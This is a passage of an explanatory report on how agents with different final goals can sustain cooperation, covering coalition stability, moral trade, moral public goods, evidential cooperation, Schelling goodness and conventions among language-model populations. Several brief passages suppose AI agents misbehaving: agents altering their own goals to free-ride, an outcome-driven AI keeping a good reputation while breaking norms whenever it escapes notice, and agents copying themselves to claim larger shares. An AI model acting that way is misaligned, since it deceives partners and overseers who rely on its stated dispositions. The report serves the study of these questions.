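Now suppose that each agent loses 5 by breaking an agreement. A pair that leaves then gets 80 in total, the same as by staying. No pair gains by leaving, so the equal split is stable, even though the agents' final goals are as different as before.

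Concern for one another can have the same effect. If each agent gives the others' payoffs a weight of *w* and its own a weight of 1, staying is worth 40 + 80*w*. Leaving with a partner and splitting the 90 equally is worth 45 + 45*w*, because the excluded agent gets 0. Staying is at least as good if *w* is 1/7 or more, and then no unequal split would make both members of a pair better off than staying.

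This concern has to include the agent that would be left out. If A and B care about each other but not about C, each gains 5 + 5*w* by leaving together, so their concern makes them more likely to leave.

Concern for others' payoffs also prevents waste better than it prevents unfairness. In Heitzig's model, A and B can sign first and admit C later, which gives them 55, 55 and 10. The total is still 120, so A prefers this to an equal split of 40 each unless it cares about the others' payoffs as much as its own. If the three had already agreed to split equally, a loss of 15 for breaking that agreement would prevent this.

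The equal split fails again if only A and B bear the cost of 5. C can offer A 47 of the 90 and keep 43. A has 42 after the cost, so both do better than 40. No other division works. To keep any pair from leaving, A and B would need at least 80 between them, and each of the two pairs that include C would need at least 85. These minimums add up to 250, but the three pairs' shares always add up to 240.

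A stronger norm can make up for this, but the agents who hold it then get less.

| Agents who hold the norm | Lowest cost that allows a stable division | Stable division at that cost |
|---|---|---|
| A, B and C | 5 | 40 each |
| A and B | 7.5 | 37.5 each for A and B, 45 for C |
| Only A | 15 | 30 for A, 45 each for B and C |

An agent can therefore get a larger share by not holding the norm, as long as the others know that it doesn't.

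If the agents insist on an equal split, a stronger norm helps only if enough of them hold it. Suppose *n* agents share equally, those who hold the norm never break it, and any group of at least *k* agents would gain by leaving. The agreement is stable only if fewer than *k* agents lack the norm, so at least *n* − *k* + 1 must hold it. In the three-agent job, at least two agents must hold it. Among 100 agents, at least 34 must hold the norm if only groups of 67 or more would gain by leaving, and at least 91 must if any group of ten or more would gain.

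## Compromise between agents with different goals

Agents that keep their own final goals can still gain from a deal if each gives up something it values little for something it values more. In *Moral Trade*, Ord (2015) uses the title phrase for such a deal when it is "made possible by differences in the parties' moral views".

In Ord's example, Victoria is a vegetarian because farm animals suffer. Paul gives a tenth of his income to fight poverty, and eats meat mainly because it is convenient. They agree that Victoria will give 1% of her income to fight poverty and Paul will become a vegetarian. Victoria roughly doubles her effect on animal suffering at a modest cost, and Paul secures several hundred dollars a year for poor people for a small inconvenience.

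Each has to trust that the other is keeping to the deal, and receipts and deposits can help with this. Each also has to trust that the other would not have acted the same way without the deal, and contracts don't help with that. Paul may have been about to give up meat anyway. Someone with no concern for animals might even start eating meat in the hope of being paid to stop.

### A contest or a certain share

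In *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, Tomasik (2013) imagines two movements racing to build the first artificial general intelligence, which would let the winner impose its values on the future. Deep ecologists want to preserve wild ecosystems, including the suffering in them, while animal welfarists want to end that suffering, even if most wild habitats disappear. Each side has a 50% chance of winning and values victory at 100 and defeat at 0, so each side's expected value from the contest is 50.

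Suppose they instead agree to remove 60% of the suffering wild animals, starting with those the ecologists care about least, such as insects that larger animals don't depend on. They also agree to keep some of every species. If each side finds this about 60% as good as total victory, each gets 60 for certain instead of an expected 50.

Both sides gain from compromise because each can satisfy its most important wishes with little loss to the other. In Tomasik's example, if the welfarists get *w*, the ecologists can get 100 − *w*²/100, so a payoff of 60 for the welfarists leaves the ecologists 64. If every point one side gained took a full point from the other, the best equal compromise would be 50 each, which is no better than the contest.

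A weaker side also gains from compromise, but from a lower starting point. If the ecologists have an 80% chance of winning, the contest is worth 80 to them and 20 to the welfarists, and the Nash solution gives the two sides about 89 and 33, respectively. Tomasik accepts that such bargains favor the more powerful side, regardless of what people think is fair.

The model assumes that both sides agree on the odds. If each believes it has a 70% chance of winning, each has an expected payoff of 70 from the contest, and no point on Tomasik's curve gives both that much. The sides also need a way to hold the winner to the compromise, because the winner will have little to fear from the loser once it controls the AI.

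### Which goals leave room for a deal

Compromise is easiest when agents care about different things. Suppose one agent gets 80% of its possible value from planets and 20% from stars, while another gets 20% from planets and 80% from stars. If they split the planets and stars equally, each gets 50% of its possible value. If the first takes all the planets and the second takes all the stars, each gets 80%. Agents can also trade if they care about different places or times.

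It also matters how much an agent gains from having more of the same thing. Suppose two equally strong agents can fight over all the available matter, split it equally, or draw lots for all of it. Fighting destroys 10% of the matter. The table shows each agent's expected utility, where 1 is the value of getting everything.

| How utility grows with an agent's share | Fight | Equal split | Draw lots |
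|---|---|---|---|
| Square root of the share (diminishing returns) | 0.47 | 0.71 | 0.50 |
| In proportion (unlimited appetite) | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Square of the share (increasing returns) | 0.41 | 0.25 | 0.50 |

Agents with diminishing returns are *risk-averse*, meaning they prefer a certain share to a gamble with the same average, so they do much better by splitting. An agent with increasing returns would rather gamble. Tomasik gives the example of an agent that thinks the value of a happy brain rises with the square of its size, though he expects such agents to be rare.

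Compromise benefits both agents even if only one is risk-averse, as when people buy insurance from a company that can easily bear the risk. If an agent with square-root utility faces a risk-neutral one, and fighting destroys nothing, the risk-averse agent would accept as little as 25% of what is in dispute to avoid fighting. The Nash solution gives it 37%. It gets the smaller share because it has more to fear from a breakdown in negotiations.

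### Two products, one supply of matter

Suppose one agent wants to turn all matter into paperclips and the other wants to turn it all into staples. If each values every additional unit as much as the last, they are in the middle row of the table. A deal saves them only the 10% that fighting would destroy. Tomasik points out that without that damage, they would be indifferent between a guaranteed split and the contest.

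A *hybrid good*, which serves both goals, would give the agents more to gain from compromise. Suppose a new design lets 30% of the matter in staples also count as paperclips. If the staple agent takes 60 of 100 units of matter, it gets 60, and the paperclip agent gets the other 40 plus 18 from the staples, for a total of 58. Both get more than the 50 they would each get from an equal split without the new design.

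Hybrid designs that serve both agents' goals at once are unlikely to exist when those goals are very specific. Similar goals can be harder to combine than dissimilar ones, since two people devoted to different gods may have less to offer each other than either has to offer an environmentalist. For two equally strong agents with unlimited appetites for resources, even a perfect hybrid can only double what each gets, because each could already devote half the resources entirely to its own goal.

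### Agents that want each other to fail

Parties who directly oppose each other on one issue can still make a deal if they agree about something else. In another of Ord's examples, Rebecca plans to give $1,000 to a gun-rights charity and Christopher plans to give $1,000 to a gun-control charity. Their gifts would roughly cancel out, so they agree to give the $2,000 to Oxfam, which both support.

The deal can still work if the agents disagree about some facts. If each thinks its own side's campaigners are twice as effective as the other side's, each sees the two planned gifts together as worth a net $500 to its cause. Both still prefer the deal if they think a dollar to Oxfam does more than a quarter as much good as a dollar to their own campaign.

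Opposing causes spend billions of dollars working against each other, but few people make deals to avoid this. A website called Repledge planned to match Republican and Democratic donors before the 2012 US election and send their money to charity, but it closed before any trades took place, probably because of legal uncertainty. Tomasik suggests that such deals may also be rare because donors overrate their own side's effectiveness, or give partly to show which side they are on.

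No compromise can help both agents when their goals are totally opposed. Suppose each agent's utility is its own success minus *k* times the other's. An agreement that adds 10 to the success of both changes each agent's utility by 10(1 − *k*), so both gain if *k* is below 1. At exactly 1, their goals are totally opposed, because whatever one gains the other loses. Above 1, each would rather see both fail, and they would both accept only agreements that reduce their combined success.

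### Goods that many agents value a little

Agents with unlimited wants can gain far more from a deal if they share even a minor goal. In *Moral public goods*, Paul Christiano imagines a kingdom of a thousand nobles and a million peasants. Each noble earns as much as 10,000 peasants and cares as much about their own welfare as about that of all the peasants combined. An extra dollar benefits a peasant 10,000 times as much as a noble, but a noble gives each peasant's welfare only a millionth of the weight of their own. A noble therefore values a dollar given to a peasant at only one cent. But if all thousand nobles give a dollar, each gives up $1 for a result they value at $10.

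Christiano calls such redistribution a *moral public good*. Many people want it for moral reasons, but nobody wants it enough to pay for it alone. The incentives are the same as in the public goods game, except that each contributor benefits from knowing that somebody else is better off.

Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026) applies the idea to a very rich future. In its example, 10 billion people share $100 trillion equally. Each person can spend their share on basic goods, which have diminishing returns; on simulated copies of themselves, which nobody else values; or on flourishing civilisations, which everybody values slightly. Each person values a dollar spent on their own copies 5 billion times as much as a dollar spent on civilisations.

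| Who decides | Basic goods | Copies of themselves | Flourishing civilisations |
|---|---|---|---|
| One ruler who owns everything | $400 | Almost $100 trillion | $0 |
| 10 billion people acting separately | $4 trillion | $96 trillion | $0 |
| 10 billion people acting together | $1 trillion | $0 | $99 trillion |

When everyone acts together, each dollar a person gives up brings $10 billion for the shared goal, which outweighs the factor of 5 billion. With fewer than 5 billion people, the shared goal would get nothing.

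The result depends on what people want. Many people today seem to give a fixed share of their income to good causes regardless of how much good the money does, so coordination would not make them give more. Some people may also prefer to coordinate with a smaller group. For example, someone who values the good of their nation 100 times as much as the good of the world would rather pool money with a billion compatriots than with all 10 billion people. And some widely shared goals may be bad, such as punishing wrongdoers excessively.

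### Why deals don't stop free-riding

Each person would still prefer the others to pay. A contract that takes effect only if everyone signs removes this temptation, and the linked contracts described earlier work this way. But among millions of people, a single refusal or mistake would cancel the contract.

Suppose instead that the contract takes effect if 90% sign. A signature then matters only if the total would fall just short without it, so each person is tempted to leave it to the others. Forethought calculated the equilibrium in which everyone signs with the same probability. With 100 million people who value a dollar of the shared good at a thousandth of a dollar spent on themselves, the contract succeeds 99% of the time. If they value it at a hundred-thousandth, it succeeds only 0.001% of the time, even though success would give each signatory a benefit worth $900 for every $1 they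 contributed.

Agents that can change their own goals have another way to free-ride. If an agent expects others to propose a contract, it can stop caring about the shared good beforehand. The organisers will leave it out because it has no reason to sign, and the others will provide what it originally wanted. If everyone does this, nobody contributes. The organisers could commit to including everyone who *ever* cared about the good, but the agents could try to change their goals before the organisers commit.

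Forethought therefore favours governments that can tax people for goods they vote for, while keeping power widely spread. It has looked less closely at schemes with several rounds, in which people could see who had contributed. The folk theorem gives some reason for hope about such schemes, although in the earlier calculations for large groups, errors easily undermine collective punishment.

### Cooperation with agents out of reach

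*Evidential cooperation in large worlds* (ECL) is a proposed way to avoid free-riding without a contract or even contact between agents. Oesterheld (2017) set out the idea in *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making*, extending the earlier argument for cooperating with a similar agent. The universe is probably so large that it contains many similar agents too far apart to affect one another. Some of them have different goals and care about what happens elsewhere, so an agent that takes the others' goals into account gains evidence that they do the same for it.

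If the argument works, free-riding is impossible, because an agent that keeps its money learns that similar agents probably keep theirs. Even a sole ruler of Earth would have other agents to cooperate with. Forethought measures the benefit by dividing the number of similar agents who share the common goal by the number who share the private one. If an agent values its private goal a thousand times as much as the common goal, it should fund the common goal when this ratio is above a thousand.

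The ratio could be small, however. Agents that decide alike may also want the same things for themselves, and Forethought's researchers disagree about how closely the two are linked. Treutlein (2023) shows in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* that the gains also depend on how common an agent believes the other goals are. In a model with two kinds of agent and square-root returns, the gains fall roughly with the square of that belief, so halving it leaves about a quarter of the gains. With logarithmic returns, they fall more slowly.

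Compromises between distant agents can also be unstable. Treutlein finds that some groups could do better by compromising only among themselves than under the Nash bargaining solution for everyone. If those left out would then simply pursue their own goals, the core may be empty, which means that no compromise is stable.

The most contested premise, which causal decision theory rejects, is that an agent should act on evidence about choices it cannot influence. *ECL potential objections and FAQ* defends this premise with a bet devised by the philosopher Arif Ahmed. The bet is about whether the past has caused you to take Bet 2.

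| | Proposition true | Proposition false |
|---|---|---|
| **Take Bet 1** | Win 10 | Lose 1 |
| **Take Bet 2** | Win 1 | Lose 10 |

Bet 1 pays more in each column, and nobody can change the past, so causal decision theory seems to recommend it. But anyone who takes Bet 1 makes the proposition false and loses 1, while anyone who takes Bet 2 wins 1. One critic replies that a sensible causal theorist would also take Bet 2, because the choice settles whether the proposition is true.

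Even if Ahmed is right about this bet, ECL needs a further step. In the bet, the choice guarantees the result, but in ECL one agent's choice may be only weak evidence about what strangers in another part of the universe will choose. Defenders of ECL answer that weak evidence about each stranger is sufficient if there are enough of them.

### What partial agreement could achieve

In *Convergence and Compromise* (Forethought, 2025), Fin Moorhouse and Will MacAskill ask whether compromise could make the long-run future nearly as good as possible. They assume that only a narrow range of futures would achieve most of the possible value, and doubt that most people will come to agree on which ones. But they think a minority might agree, perhaps as few as one person in a million, and could trade with everyone else.

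Suppose most people want a pleasant version of ordinary human life, and a small group wants as much happiness as possible. The majority could have the Milky Way and the minority all the other galaxies within reach. Each group would get nearly everything it wants, even if the minority started with little power. Advanced AI could help find and enforce such deals.

Moorhouse and MacAskill consider compromise the most likely route to a near-best future, but not a likely outcome. Once people are extremely rich, they may have satisfied every desire that has a limit, and their remaining desires may be unlimited and incompatible. MacAskill estimates that if humanity survives, the future will achieve about 5% to 10% of its possible value on average.

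They also warn that threats could cancel the gains. An agent that doesn't care about animals could threaten to mistreat vast numbers of them unless an agent that does care hands over resources. If a unit of resources can do 100 times as much harm as good, the harm from using 1% of all resources to carry out threats would outweigh the good done by the other 99%. Even threats that nobody carries out could transfer resources to the agents most willing to make them.

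Forethought's later work on moral public goods partly addresses the worry about unlimited desires. Trade in hybrid goods does little for agents with such desires, but pooling money for a shared goal works especially well for them. Pooling requires that the agents share a goal and have a way to stop free-riding.

Replies to the problem of threats are less complete. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Oesterheld proposed in 2016 that an agent adopt a *surrogate goal*, a concern for something its owner doesn't value, such as preventing others from burning their own money. If the agent cares about this exactly as much as about harm to its owner, a threat to burn money works as well as a threat to hurt the owner, but carrying it out does the owner no harm. A surrogate goal does not stop extortion, because the owner may still have to make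 concessions to prevent the threat from being carried out. DiGiovanni's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (2026) adds that AI systems might rule out such arrangements by making incompatible commitments first.

Timing may also matter for ordinary compromises. Rivals who don't yet know which of them will win have a reason to guarantee the loser a share, but the winner no longer has that reason once the outcome is known.

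## Norms that very different agents could accept

A compromise lasts only if the parties keep to it after circumstances change, which usually requires them to follow some rule of conduct. A norm against breaking agreements can keep three agents cooperating even when their final goals have nothing in common, as in the job worth 120. But the agents in that example already had the norm. A norm suits a coalition of very different agents if it passes four tests.

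1. Every kind of member does better if all follow the norm than if nobody does.
2. Members can tell when somebody has broken it.
3. It still holds when some members could profit by leaving together.
4. Agents with different designs and training apply it to the same case in the same way.

These tests and the verdicts below are this report's own judgements, not taken from the literature. They are based on the results described so far, and some are close calls.

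| Norm | Every kind of member gains | Breaches are recognisable | Holds against breakaway groups | Different agents apply it alike |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reciprocity | Only those with something to offer | Mostly | No | Partly |
| Promise-keeping | Yes | If the terms are precise | If members promised to stay | Mostly |
| Honesty | On average | Often not | No | Mostly |
| Non-aggression, respect for boundaries | Unless one could win cheaply | Mostly | Only against theft and attack | Where boundaries are clear |
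| Equal division | Not always | Once members agree what to count | No | No |
| Toleration | Not those who care how others live | Mostly | No | Partly |
| Maximising welfare | No | No | If all sincerely hold it | No |

Promise-keeping is the easiest norm for very different agents to accept because it leaves them free to choose what to promise. An agent that wants paperclips and one that wants staples can each make only the promises that suit them. If A and B gain by leaving C out of a three-agent job, reciprocity and honesty don't stop them, since they can announce their departure truthfully and go on returning each other's favours. A promise to stay with C does stop them if they would lose more by breaking it than they would gain by leaving. A weakness of the norm is that if agents keep promises they made under threat, others have a reason to threaten them.

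Honesty raises agents' gains on average, but some agents do better when everyone exaggerates. In the earlier example of a buyer and a seller with private valuations between 0 and 100, exaggeration lowers the total gains. But a buyer that values the item at 100 would gain 25 on average if both were honest and 28 if both exaggerated. That buyer would accept a norm of honesty only before it knew its own valuation. Other agents also can't check its valuation, so they wouldn't notice if it lied.

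Equal division raises the conflict between fairness norms described earlier, and it is also difficult for software agents because they can copy themselves. If two agents share 100 hours of computing time equally and one makes nine copies of itself, it and its copies can claim about 91 hours. The agents would first have to agree on what counts as one agent.

A shared ideal of maximising welfare would keep the three-agent group together, since leaving lowers the total from 120 to 90. But an agent that makes paperclips and feels nothing has no welfare of its own to promote, and agents that accept the ideal may disagree about whose welfare counts. It is also hard to prove that an agent has failed to maximise welfare.

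### Excuses that nobody can check

Allowing exceptions makes a norm more efficient but harder to police. *Why human societies adopt rigid moral rules* (Lie-Panis, Fitouchi and colleagues, 2026) starts from a sign at an Oxford college that told people to keep off the grass unless they had a good reason. People can judge such reasons, yet most societies rely on rules that allow few exceptions.

In the model, agents first decide whether to contribute to a public good. Some face hardship, so contributing would hurt them more than it would help the group, and others may pretend to. Partners then decide whom to trust. Agents differ in patience, and only the more patient ones repay trust. Under a *flexible* norm, partners still trust agents that didn't contribute but seem to have had an excuse. Under a *rigid* norm, they trust only those that contributed.

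Suppose trusting an agent means giving up 1 unit and getting back 2 if the agent repays the trust, so trust is worthwhile only if more than half of agents repay it. Suppose 20% of agents face real hardship, 70% of all agents would repay trust, and 40% of fake excuses succeed. If 20% of agents would fake an excuse, 53% of the excused agents are trustworthy, and partners gain on average by being lenient. If 30% would fake one, only 47% are, and a flexible norm that accepts excuses collapses. A rigid norm can survive in this population because it accepts no excuses, so agents gain nothing by faking them. But under a rigid norm, some agents contribute when they shouldn't, and others lose their partners' trust through bad luck.

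AI agents have plenty of excuses that others can't check. When o3-mini left requests unanswered in the experiment by Yadav and colleagues, it was unclear whether the model was overloaded or unwilling. Lie-Panis and colleagues predict that norms will be flexible among friends and wherever hardship is easy to verify, and rigid among strangers. If agents kept reliable workload logs that others could inspect, a coalition could probably sustain more lenient norms.

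### Schelling goodness

Suppose two people agree to meet in Paris tomorrow but lose phone contact before choosing a place or time. Many people would go to the Eiffel Tower at noon because they would expect the other person to think of it too. Such a choice is called a *Schelling point*, after the economist Thomas Schelling.

*Schelling Goodness, and Shared Morality as a Goal* (Critch, 2026) applies this idea to moral questions. The *Schelling answer* to a question is the most common answer that a population's members would give if they answered separately, with little or no communication, and it were common knowledge that everyone was trying to give the most common answer. (*Common knowledge* means that everyone knows this, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on.) An action is Schelling-good if the Schelling answer is "good" when the only options are "good" and "bad". The widest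 population that Critch considers is all intelligent civilisations, which share no history.

Critch stipulates the wish to agree, the common knowledge and the forced choice, and does not claim that real civilisations are trying to agree. The verdicts are also *pro tanto*, meaning they hold other things being equal. "Stealing is bad" means that theft counts against a plan, not that it is never justified.

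Critch defines stealing broadly as taking resources across another agent's boundary without permission, in a way that upsets expectations about who controls what. The argument that stealing is Schelling-bad has five steps.

1. Every civilisation needs some stable expectations about who controls which resources, so most would develop norms against stealing.
2. It is hard to describe a civilisation that openly treats stealing as good, because its members would have to spend heavily on guarding everything.
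3. This contrast is simple enough for very different minds to notice.
4. Agents that are trying to match one another's answers expect the others to notice it too, and this strengthens their confidence in "bad".
5. "Bad" is therefore the Schelling answer.

Mutually beneficial trade is Schelling-good by a similar argument. Critch gives extra weight to norms that work between groups as well as within them, because such norms let larger civilisations form, and these contain more of the population.

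Critch also argues that agreement becomes easier to predict as the population grows. If each respondent independently has a 60% chance of answering "bad", a majority of a group of 11 will give that answer about 75% of the time, and a majority of a group of 101 about 98%. Predicting the majority's answer this way requires knowing which way the population leans, and we have no sample of other civilisations.

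Even in the Paris example, the choice of meeting place depends on who is playing. One Parisian reader would have gone to the square in front of Notre-Dame. The same reader found that a Gemini model chose the Eiffel Tower when asked in English and Notre-Dame when asked in French.

Other readers questioned Critch's framing, since a civilisation that robs only outsiders might say that "stealing" lumps together two different things, robbing members and robbing outsiders. Critch replies that theft between groups is theft at the next scale up, where the groups are members of something larger.

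Wei Dai goes further, objecting that a civilisation made up entirely of agents aligned with one central intelligence might never develop a moral concept of stealing. The central intelligence could take back an agent's resources without its permission, as a programmer does when shutting down a coding agent that has gone wrong. Critch suggests that agents under such constant control may be better described as parts of one agent. If so, however, the argument covers only civilisations whose members have separate interests.

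### From recognising a norm to following it

Critch distinguishes between recognising a norm, endorsing it and adhering to it. In some communities Critch knew, everybody knew they were expected to call premarital sex "bad", but most people were having it anyway. Agents could likewise all name the Schelling answer about stealing in a coordination game and still steal outside it.

Critch argues that agents have a strategic reason to follow simple, widely recognised norms, because those that do can find more partners and avoid constant hostility. *Respect for Boundaries as Non-Arbitrary Coordination Norms* illustrates this with poker. Players who see deceptive tricks tolerated at one table will leave for another, so tables where fair play is enforced attract the players worth playing with. This works only if there are other tables and honest players can tell which ones are fair.

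The pro tanto wording makes agreement easy but settles very little. Critch doesn't expect easy agreement on exceptions such as war, self-defence and emergencies. Two agents can both believe that stealing is bad and still fight over a computing cluster if each thinks it owns the cluster.

Critch had earlier applied similar reasoning to civilisations that can never communicate, the setting of evidential cooperation in large worlds. Each civilisation should work out which norms nearly all of them would endorse, rather than guess what one distant civilisation wants. Critch thinks the most likely candidates concern boundaries, such as cell membranes, skin, fences, firewalls and national borders. Respecting a boundary means crossing it only with the consent of whoever is inside.

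Dai asked why such civilisations wouldn't merge their utility functions instead. Critch answered that a merger needs norms of its own, for example to deal with parties that exaggerate their preferences to gain a larger share. But Critch doubts that AI systems would automatically discover and obey such norms.

### Constrained maximisers

In 1986, the philosopher David Gauthier tried to show that even an agent with no moral concerns has reason to adopt and follow a norm of fair cooperation. He compared two dispositions. A *straightforward maximiser* always takes the action that benefits it most. A *constrained maximiser* cooperates on fair terms with those it expects to do the same, even when defecting would benefit it more, and treats everyone else as a straightforward maximiser would. The argument has four premises.

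1. Agents often do better if all cooperate than if each maximises its own payoff.
2. Agents are partly transparent, so others can often tell which disposition an agent has.
3. Constrained maximisers therefore get chances to cooperate that straightforward maximisers miss, and these are worth more than what they lose when somebody deceives them.
4. If it is rational to adopt a disposition, it is rational to act on it.

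The third premise depends on numbers. In the prisoner's dilemma used throughout, let *s* be the share of constrained maximisers in the population. When two of them meet, they recognise each other and cooperate with probability *m*. When one meets a straightforward maximiser, it mistakenly cooperates with probability *e*, and otherwise both defect. The average payoffs are then

constrained: 1 + *sm* − (1 − *s*)*e*

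straightforward: 1 + 2*se*

The constrained disposition does better if *m*/*e*, the ratio of constrained agents' chance of recognising one another to their chance of being fooled, is above 1 + 1/*s*, where *s* is their share of the population. The ratio must be above 3 if half the population is constrained, and above 11 if only a tenth is. The disposition is therefore hard to establish when few agents have it, but fairly easy to maintain once it is common.

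Many critics reject the fourth premise. Once a partner has cooperated, defecting still gives a payoff 1 higher, so behaving like a constrained maximiser may be irrational even if it is rational to become one. This objection matters less for software if a developer can fix the disposition in advance, as in program equilibrium. The second premise is harder for today's agents to satisfy, because nobody can reliably read a language model's disposition.

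Agents can also disagree about what "on fair terms" means. For two parties, Gauthier's fairness rule gives the same result as the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. An agent that considers the Nash solution fair could see a partner that follows Gauthier's rule as greedy and refuse to cooperate, even though each is a constrained maximiser by its own standards.

### The same norm for different reasons

The political philosopher John Rawls offered a different account in the 1980s and 1990s. He observed that people in free societies will go on disagreeing about religion and morality, so no single doctrine can be the basis of rules they all accept. But each person may find reasons within their own doctrine to support the same political principles. A religious believer may support freedom because she believes faith is worthless unless it is free, while a utilitarian may support it because he thinks it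 makes people happier. Rawls called this kind of agreement an *overlapping consensus*.

Rawls contrasted an overlapping consensus with a *modus vivendi*, a truce that lasts only while the balance of power does. In the sixteenth century, Catholics and Protestants both thought that rulers had a duty to uphold the true faith. They tolerated each other where neither could win, and either would have stopped if it had become strong enough. In an overlapping consensus, each side supports toleration for its own moral reasons, so it continues to support it when power shifts.

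That would pass the third test, but the argument covers only doctrines Rawls called reasonable, whose followers are already willing to propose fair terms and keep to them. An agent whose only goal is to make staples has no doctrine from which to derive toleration. It can join a truce, but it would join the consensus only if its designers had given it another value as well.

### Liberal norms and paperclips

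*Being nicer than Clippy* (Carlsmith, 2024) asks how people should treat agents with different values, including AIs, and finds much of the answer in existing liberal practice. ("Clippy" is an imaginary AI that turns everything into paperclips.) Carlsmith separates two fears about such an AI. One is that it will kill people, steal from them or overthrow their government. The other is that it will gain control over most of the future's resources and use them for something worthless.

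The distinction matters because liberal societies have firm norms against the first and much weaker ones about the second. Carlsmith imagines a group of humans who love paperclips. They are kind, obey the law, and fill their garages with boxes of paperclips. Their neighbours have no more right to interfere with them than with stamp collectors. Such norms could arguably apply to differently built agents too.

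1. Agents can divide the world into domains, each under somebody's control.
2. They can agree not to invade one another's domains, and to trade only by consent.
3. Such an agreement doesn't require them to approve of what happens inside other domains.
4. So agents with different final goals can live in peace under it.

The third premise fails for agents with what Carlsmith calls *meddling preferences*, which concern what others do in their own domains. For example, a strict utilitarian would prefer that a stamp collector's resources went to whatever produced the most happiness. Carlsmith also thinks toleration has limits, and that nobody may torture a child or a digital mind, even at home. Agents with different designs would have to agree on a list of such exceptions, and people have not agreed on one.

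The norms also don't determine who ends up with most of the resources. If the paperclip lovers worked harder than everyone else, they could end up owning most of the galaxies without breaking any rules. Carlsmith would regard that as a catastrophic waste, though different in kind from murder or theft. Dai adds that people who let such resources go can't get them back if they later decide that was a mistake.

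Carlsmith does not claim that most agents would converge on this ethic, and accepts that defending it sometimes requires force. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, replied that an agent that cares only about outcomes can keep a good reputation and still break the norms whenever it can get away with it. Such an agent may not need allies, because it can make copies of itself.

Agents of very unequal strength can both accept non-aggression, but only with boundaries that favour the stronger. In the earlier case, fighting destroys 10% of the resources and each agent values every unit equally. If one agent has an 80% chance of winning, it expects 72 of 100 units from a fight, so it would respect only a boundary that gives it at least that much. With a 99% chance, it would want at least 89.

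Uncertainty about the future makes equal boundaries more acceptable. Suppose an agent doesn't know whether it will have an 80% or a 20% chance of winning a fight. If both are equally likely, it expects 45 from fighting and prefers an equal boundary. It no longer prefers the boundary once it is more than about 59% sure of being the stronger side.

Critch similarly argues for mercy towards beings without power on the grounds that most agents would like some insurance in case they lose their own. A reader suggested that the Schelling answer might favour exploiting such beings. Critch is fairly confident that it doesn't, but much less sure how many civilisations practise mercy. Gauthier accepted the harsher implication that a morality based on mutual advantage excludes those with nothing to offer.

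### Conventions in place of agreement

In *Societal and technological progress*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues doubt that agreement on values holds diverse societies together. They reject the assumption that rational agents with enough time and information would come to share one correct set of values. Some disagreements persist however much people learn, and Leibo and colleagues propose treating them as permanent. They borrow the philosopher Richard Rorty's comparison of moral progress to sewing a large patchwork quilt.

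In their account, conventions, norms and institutions hold together people with different goals and values. Traffic rules let strangers cross a city safely whatever their destinations. Members of a legislature can pass laws while disagreeing about almost everything else. People may obey a ruling they disapprove of because they respect the court, fear punishment, benefit from the system or are used to it.

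Leibo and colleagues also use the philosopher Michael Walzer's distinction between "thin" morality, the general principles that many cultures share, such as fairness, and "thick" morality, the detailed norms of a particular community. Fairness might mean equal shares in one place, and shares according to need, effort or rank in another. People learn both kinds of morality together and cannot easily tell which of their own rules outsiders would accept. An AI that learned its norms in one setting would have the same difficulty, which is a problem for the fourth test.

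They conclude that AI agents should learn what is appropriate in each setting, under several overlapping authorities, instead of following one universal code. This suggests that a coalition should agree on who settles disputes before trying to agree on what is fair.

However, the comparison with traffic rules is too favourable. The convention of driving on one side of the road enforces itself because nobody gains by breaking it alone, whereas a fishing quota needs enforcement because each boat gains by exceeding it. Leibo and colleagues would rely on monitoring and sanctions to deal with such free-riding. They also see the concentration of power in one party as the critical danger, since a party that no court can sanction has little reason to accept a ruling. Their institutions therefore need much the same balance of power as Rawls's truce, unless the stronger parties have their own reasons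 to uphold those institutions.

### Morals in 60 societies

Societies may arrive at similar norms without sharing a philosophy. Several norms can be stable at once. When they are, evolution tends to favour those with a higher total payoff, other things being equal (Levine, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2020, *The logic of universalization guides moral judgment*).

Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse (2019), in *Is It Good to Cooperate?*, looked for shared norms in anthropologists' descriptions of 60 societies from around the world. Their theory is that morality is a collection of solutions to problems of cooperation. It predicts that seven kinds of behaviour count as good everywhere: helping family, helping one's group, returning favours, being brave, deferring to superiors, dividing disputed resources and respecting property.

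The researchers collected 3,460 paragraphs from 603 sources and recorded whether each described any of these behaviours as morally good or bad. They found 962 such judgements, and 961 were positive. The exception was a report that the Chuuk of Micronesia admired stealing openly because it showed dominance. Seven other passages about the Chuuk described respect for property as good.

This is good evidence that no society in the sample condemned these behaviours in general, but weaker evidence that every society approved of all seven. The researchers found approval of an average of 4.4 behaviours per society, so more than a third of the possible pairings of a society with a behaviour had no evidence either way. Dividing disputed resources appeared in the fewest societies, and coders at first agreed about it only slightly better than chance. The phrase "property rights" alone was enough to count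 as approval. *Universality and Cultural Diversity in Moral Reasoning and Judgment* also criticises the theory for leaving out disgust and ideas of purity.

Among the norms in the first table, the findings offer good support for reciprocity and respect for property, and keeping a contract counted as a form of reciprocity. Toleration and maximising welfare were not among the seven. Respecting property meant only not stealing from one's own group, and going to war for one's group counted as cooperation, so a norm that is universal in this sense may not extend to outsiders.

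Curry and colleagues also studied only humans, who share an evolutionary history that AIs do not. Agreement among 60 human societies is therefore weak evidence about minds with different origins. Language models are an intermediate case, because they learned from human writing.

### Conventions among language models

Language models can settle on a convention without being told to. In *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations*, Ashery and colleagues (2024) had language models play a naming game. In each round, two agents each pick a name from a list, and they gain points if the names match and lose points if they don't. Agents see the history of their own rounds but not what the rest of the population is doing. Whole populations still came to use a single name.

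The name the population settled on was often predictable. It chose M over Q, X over Y, and Alice over Bob in all 40 runs for each pair. When agents could choose from the whole alphabet, they favoured A before playing any rounds. Only the choice between F and J was close. The population chose F in 24 of 40 runs, which could easily happen by chance.

Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, object that the models may be repeating what they read in training, since the naming game is well known to researchers. The experimenters answer in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025) that agents can converge only if they adapt to what their partners do. A model that recited an answer would always settle on the same predetermined name. They add that recognising a game doesn't prove that a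 model plays it from memory, and that models in other cooperation games often behave differently from the people in published experiments.

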